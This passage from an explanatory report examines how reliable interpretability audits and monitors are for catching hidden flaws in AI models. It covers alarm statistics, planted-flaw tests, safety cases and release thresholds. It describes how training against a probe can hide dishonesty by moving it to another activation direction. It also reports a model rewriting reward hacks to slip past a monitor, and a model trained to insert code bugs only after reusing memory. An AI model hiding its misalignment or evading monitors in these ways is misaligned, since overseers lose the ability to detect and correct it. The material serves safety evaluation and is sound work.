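After an alarm, a flaw is almost five times as likely as before, but three out of four alarms are false. An alarm therefore justifies an investigation and perhaps a delay, but not retraining the model to remove a flaw it probably doesn't have. A clean result cuts the probability of a flaw by about half. The table shows how these results change with different numbers.

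| Flawed models | Flaws caught | False alarms | Chance of a flaw after an alarm | Chance of a flaw after no alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60% | 10% | 24% | 2.3% |
| 5% | 60% | 1% | 76% | 2.1% |
| 5% | 90% | 10% | 32% | 0.6% |
| 5% | 15% | 10% | 7% | 4.7% |
| 1% | 60% | 10% | 6% | 0.4% |
| 20% | 60% | 10% | 60% | 10% |

Reducing false alarms makes an alarm much stronger evidence of a flaw but hardly changes the meaning of a clean result. Catching more flaws mainly makes a clean result stronger evidence that the model has none. A developer that wants grounds to delay a release should therefore reduce false alarms first, and one that wants to claim safety should reduce missed flaws.

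The same arithmetic supports Nanda's case for layering checks. Two checks with the original error rates and independent mistakes would together catch 84% of flaws, and a model that neither flagged would have about a 1% chance of being flawed. But together they would also flag 19% of sound models. If both checks missed the same flaws, the second would add no protection.

These false-alarm rates apply to a whole audit rather than a single feature. An auditor who tests 100 features, each with an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm in a sound model. A feature comparison can easily involve more than 100 candidate features, so the auditor needs to count false alarms across the entire procedure.

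### Which rates anyone has measured

Nobody knows what share of release candidates have serious hidden flaws. Researchers have measured catch rates only on planted flaws, and the rates vary widely. The 15% in the table is the best result for agents with access to a natural language autoencoder but not to training data.

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic says its automated behavioral audit identified 7 of 10 odd behaviors that researchers had given a model through its system prompt. With only ten cases, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 93%. The audit also rated four subtly misaligned models as less aligned than their comparison models. But reviewers found some concerning behavior in the comparison models too, so those models can't be used to count false alarms.

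In a later exercise, researchers trained a model to put bugs into code only after it had used the same memory file across several sessions. Anthropic's audit missed this behavior. The company considered the result consistent with its view that audits may miss behavior that rarely or never appears in the situations they cover.

There is even less evidence about false alarms. The auditor in the sabotage game passed two harmless models, but a method that wrongly flagged half of all harmless models would still pass both a quarter of the time. Nobody has published a reliable false-alarm rate for an audit based on feature differences.

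### Internal evidence in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) presented an early argument of this kind in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, as practice for future obligations. They concluded that the risk of misaligned actions contributing substantially to a catastrophe was very low but not fully negligible. The August 2026 risk report divides its argument about misalignment into eight main claims. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026) notes that this argument is more formal than the report's treatment of automated research or weapons.

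Internal evidence can directly support such an argument. For the February report, interpretability researchers spent several person-weeks examining Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic thought this work would probably have found misaligned goals that were active in many contexts, but did not expect it to find a goal that was active only in contexts the researchers had not studied. Anthropic also acknowledged that it didn't understand its models' internal states well enough to reach a definitive judgment from them alone.

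Interpretability can also support behavioral tests indirectly. If suppressing a model's evaluation awareness barely changes its behavior, the developer has more reason to trust the test results. But this assumes that suppression would expose a flaw if there were one. In its risk update for Mythos Preview, Anthropic said it had no direct evidence that suppression would reliably expose flaws, and that it had not used suppression in its most realistic test settings.

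Another assumption is that the lines of evidence are independent. In the August report, Anthropic calls unknown severe, pervasive misalignment "very unlikely", and supports this with four weaker claims that it is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together, these claims can justify the stronger conclusion only if they don't repeat the same evidence. If the chance of such a flaw starts at 5% and each line of evidence halves the odds, four independent lines would reduce the chance to about 0.3%, but four versions of the same evidence would reduce it only to about 2.6%. The real lines probably overlap, because both the experience with earlier models and the assessment of the new one depend on Anthropic's ability to notice misbehavior.

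Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that anyone can verify such arguments yet, because companies' claims are too imprecise to confirm or disprove and there is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. Cotra would rather have outside investigators produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible. For features, that could mean publishing how often a method misses planted flaws and how often it flags sound models before using it to support a safety claim.

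### How training on a signal can spoil it

Anthropic never trained Mythos 5 directly on its probe scores, which avoided the risk of hiding dishonesty instead of removing it. Suppose a model represents dishonesty with the activation $(3, 0)$, a probe's score is the first number, and a developer adds that score to the training loss. The model could become honest, changing the activation to $(0, 0)$. It could also stay dishonest and move the same information to the second number, giving $(0, 3)$, while later layers learn to use it there. The probe's score falls from 3 to 0 in both cases, so it no longer distinguishes an honest model from a dishonest one. Penalizing a sparse autoencoder feature creates the same problem.

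Repeated checking can weaken a test even if its score never enters the training loss. In the earlier example, a flawed model has a 40% chance of passing. If a developer checks three retrained versions that still have the flaw, and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is $1 - 0.6^3 = 78\%$. If the developer released the first version to pass, that pass would be much weaker evidence of safety than a pass from a model tested only once.

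Amodei's essay compares interpretability to a medical scan that doctors repeat after treatment. The second scan is useful only if the doctors didn't choose the treatment for its effect on the scan. Anthropic tries to keep its audits and monitoring similarly independent of training by reserving them as a final test. When they reveal a problem, staff build a simpler evaluation that reproduces it and use that to compare possible fixes. The training data for the fix comes from a source separate from both. The company acknowledges that the findings still influence training indirectly.

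Anthropic reported that it did not train Mythos Preview against monitors that read activations or written reasoning, with two exceptions involving written reasoning. Filters that could read earlier models' reasoning had helped select some training data, and a technical error had given the reward code access to the model's reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes.

Anthropic also tested how well its training monitor withstood deliberate evasion by asking Mythos Preview to rewrite examples of reward hacking that the monitor had reliably caught. A single rewrite made detection less frequent but never brought a hack below the level that counts as a severe issue. With up to 50 attempts and access to the monitor's reasoning, the model got about 40% of the hacks below that level. The monitor was not a feature detector and the test involved no training, so the percentage may not apply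 to internal signals. The test does show that feedback can greatly help a model evade a check.

### Published thresholds

No developer or government appears to have published a threshold at which a feature-level finding must delay or stop a release. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, has been in effect since July (Anthropic, 2026). The August risk report describes updated thresholds for automated AI research and new biological or chemical weapons. These thresholds depend on what a model can do, not on which features are active. Even they can be hard to apply, and METR disagreed with Anthropic over the early warning threshold for automated research.

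The EU's code of practice and California's law don't fill this gap. In a 2025 essay, Amodei opposed requiring companies to run interpretability checks because it wasn't clear what a law should require. He proposed instead that companies be required to disclose how they use interpretability to test models before release. Outsiders could then compare companies' practices, but the disclosures wouldn't establish what a company should do about a bad result.

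A company can also hold back models without a specific internal finding. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, November 30, 2026) reported that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models. The stated reason was to let safety and security measures keep up with development.

A useful release rule would specify the measurement, controls, threshold and response before anyone saw the results. For example, a developer could run 500 test scenarios twice, once while suppressing the model's evaluation awareness and once while steering with an unrelated vector. If severe misbehavior were at least 3 percentage points more common under suppression, the developer would postpone the release and repeat the affected tests in more realistic settings. If the true rate were 5% under both kinds of steering and the runs were independent, chance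 alone would trigger the rule 1% to 2% of the time. The rule would require only a delay and retesting because the result would cast doubt on the safety tests without identifying the cause of the misbehavior.
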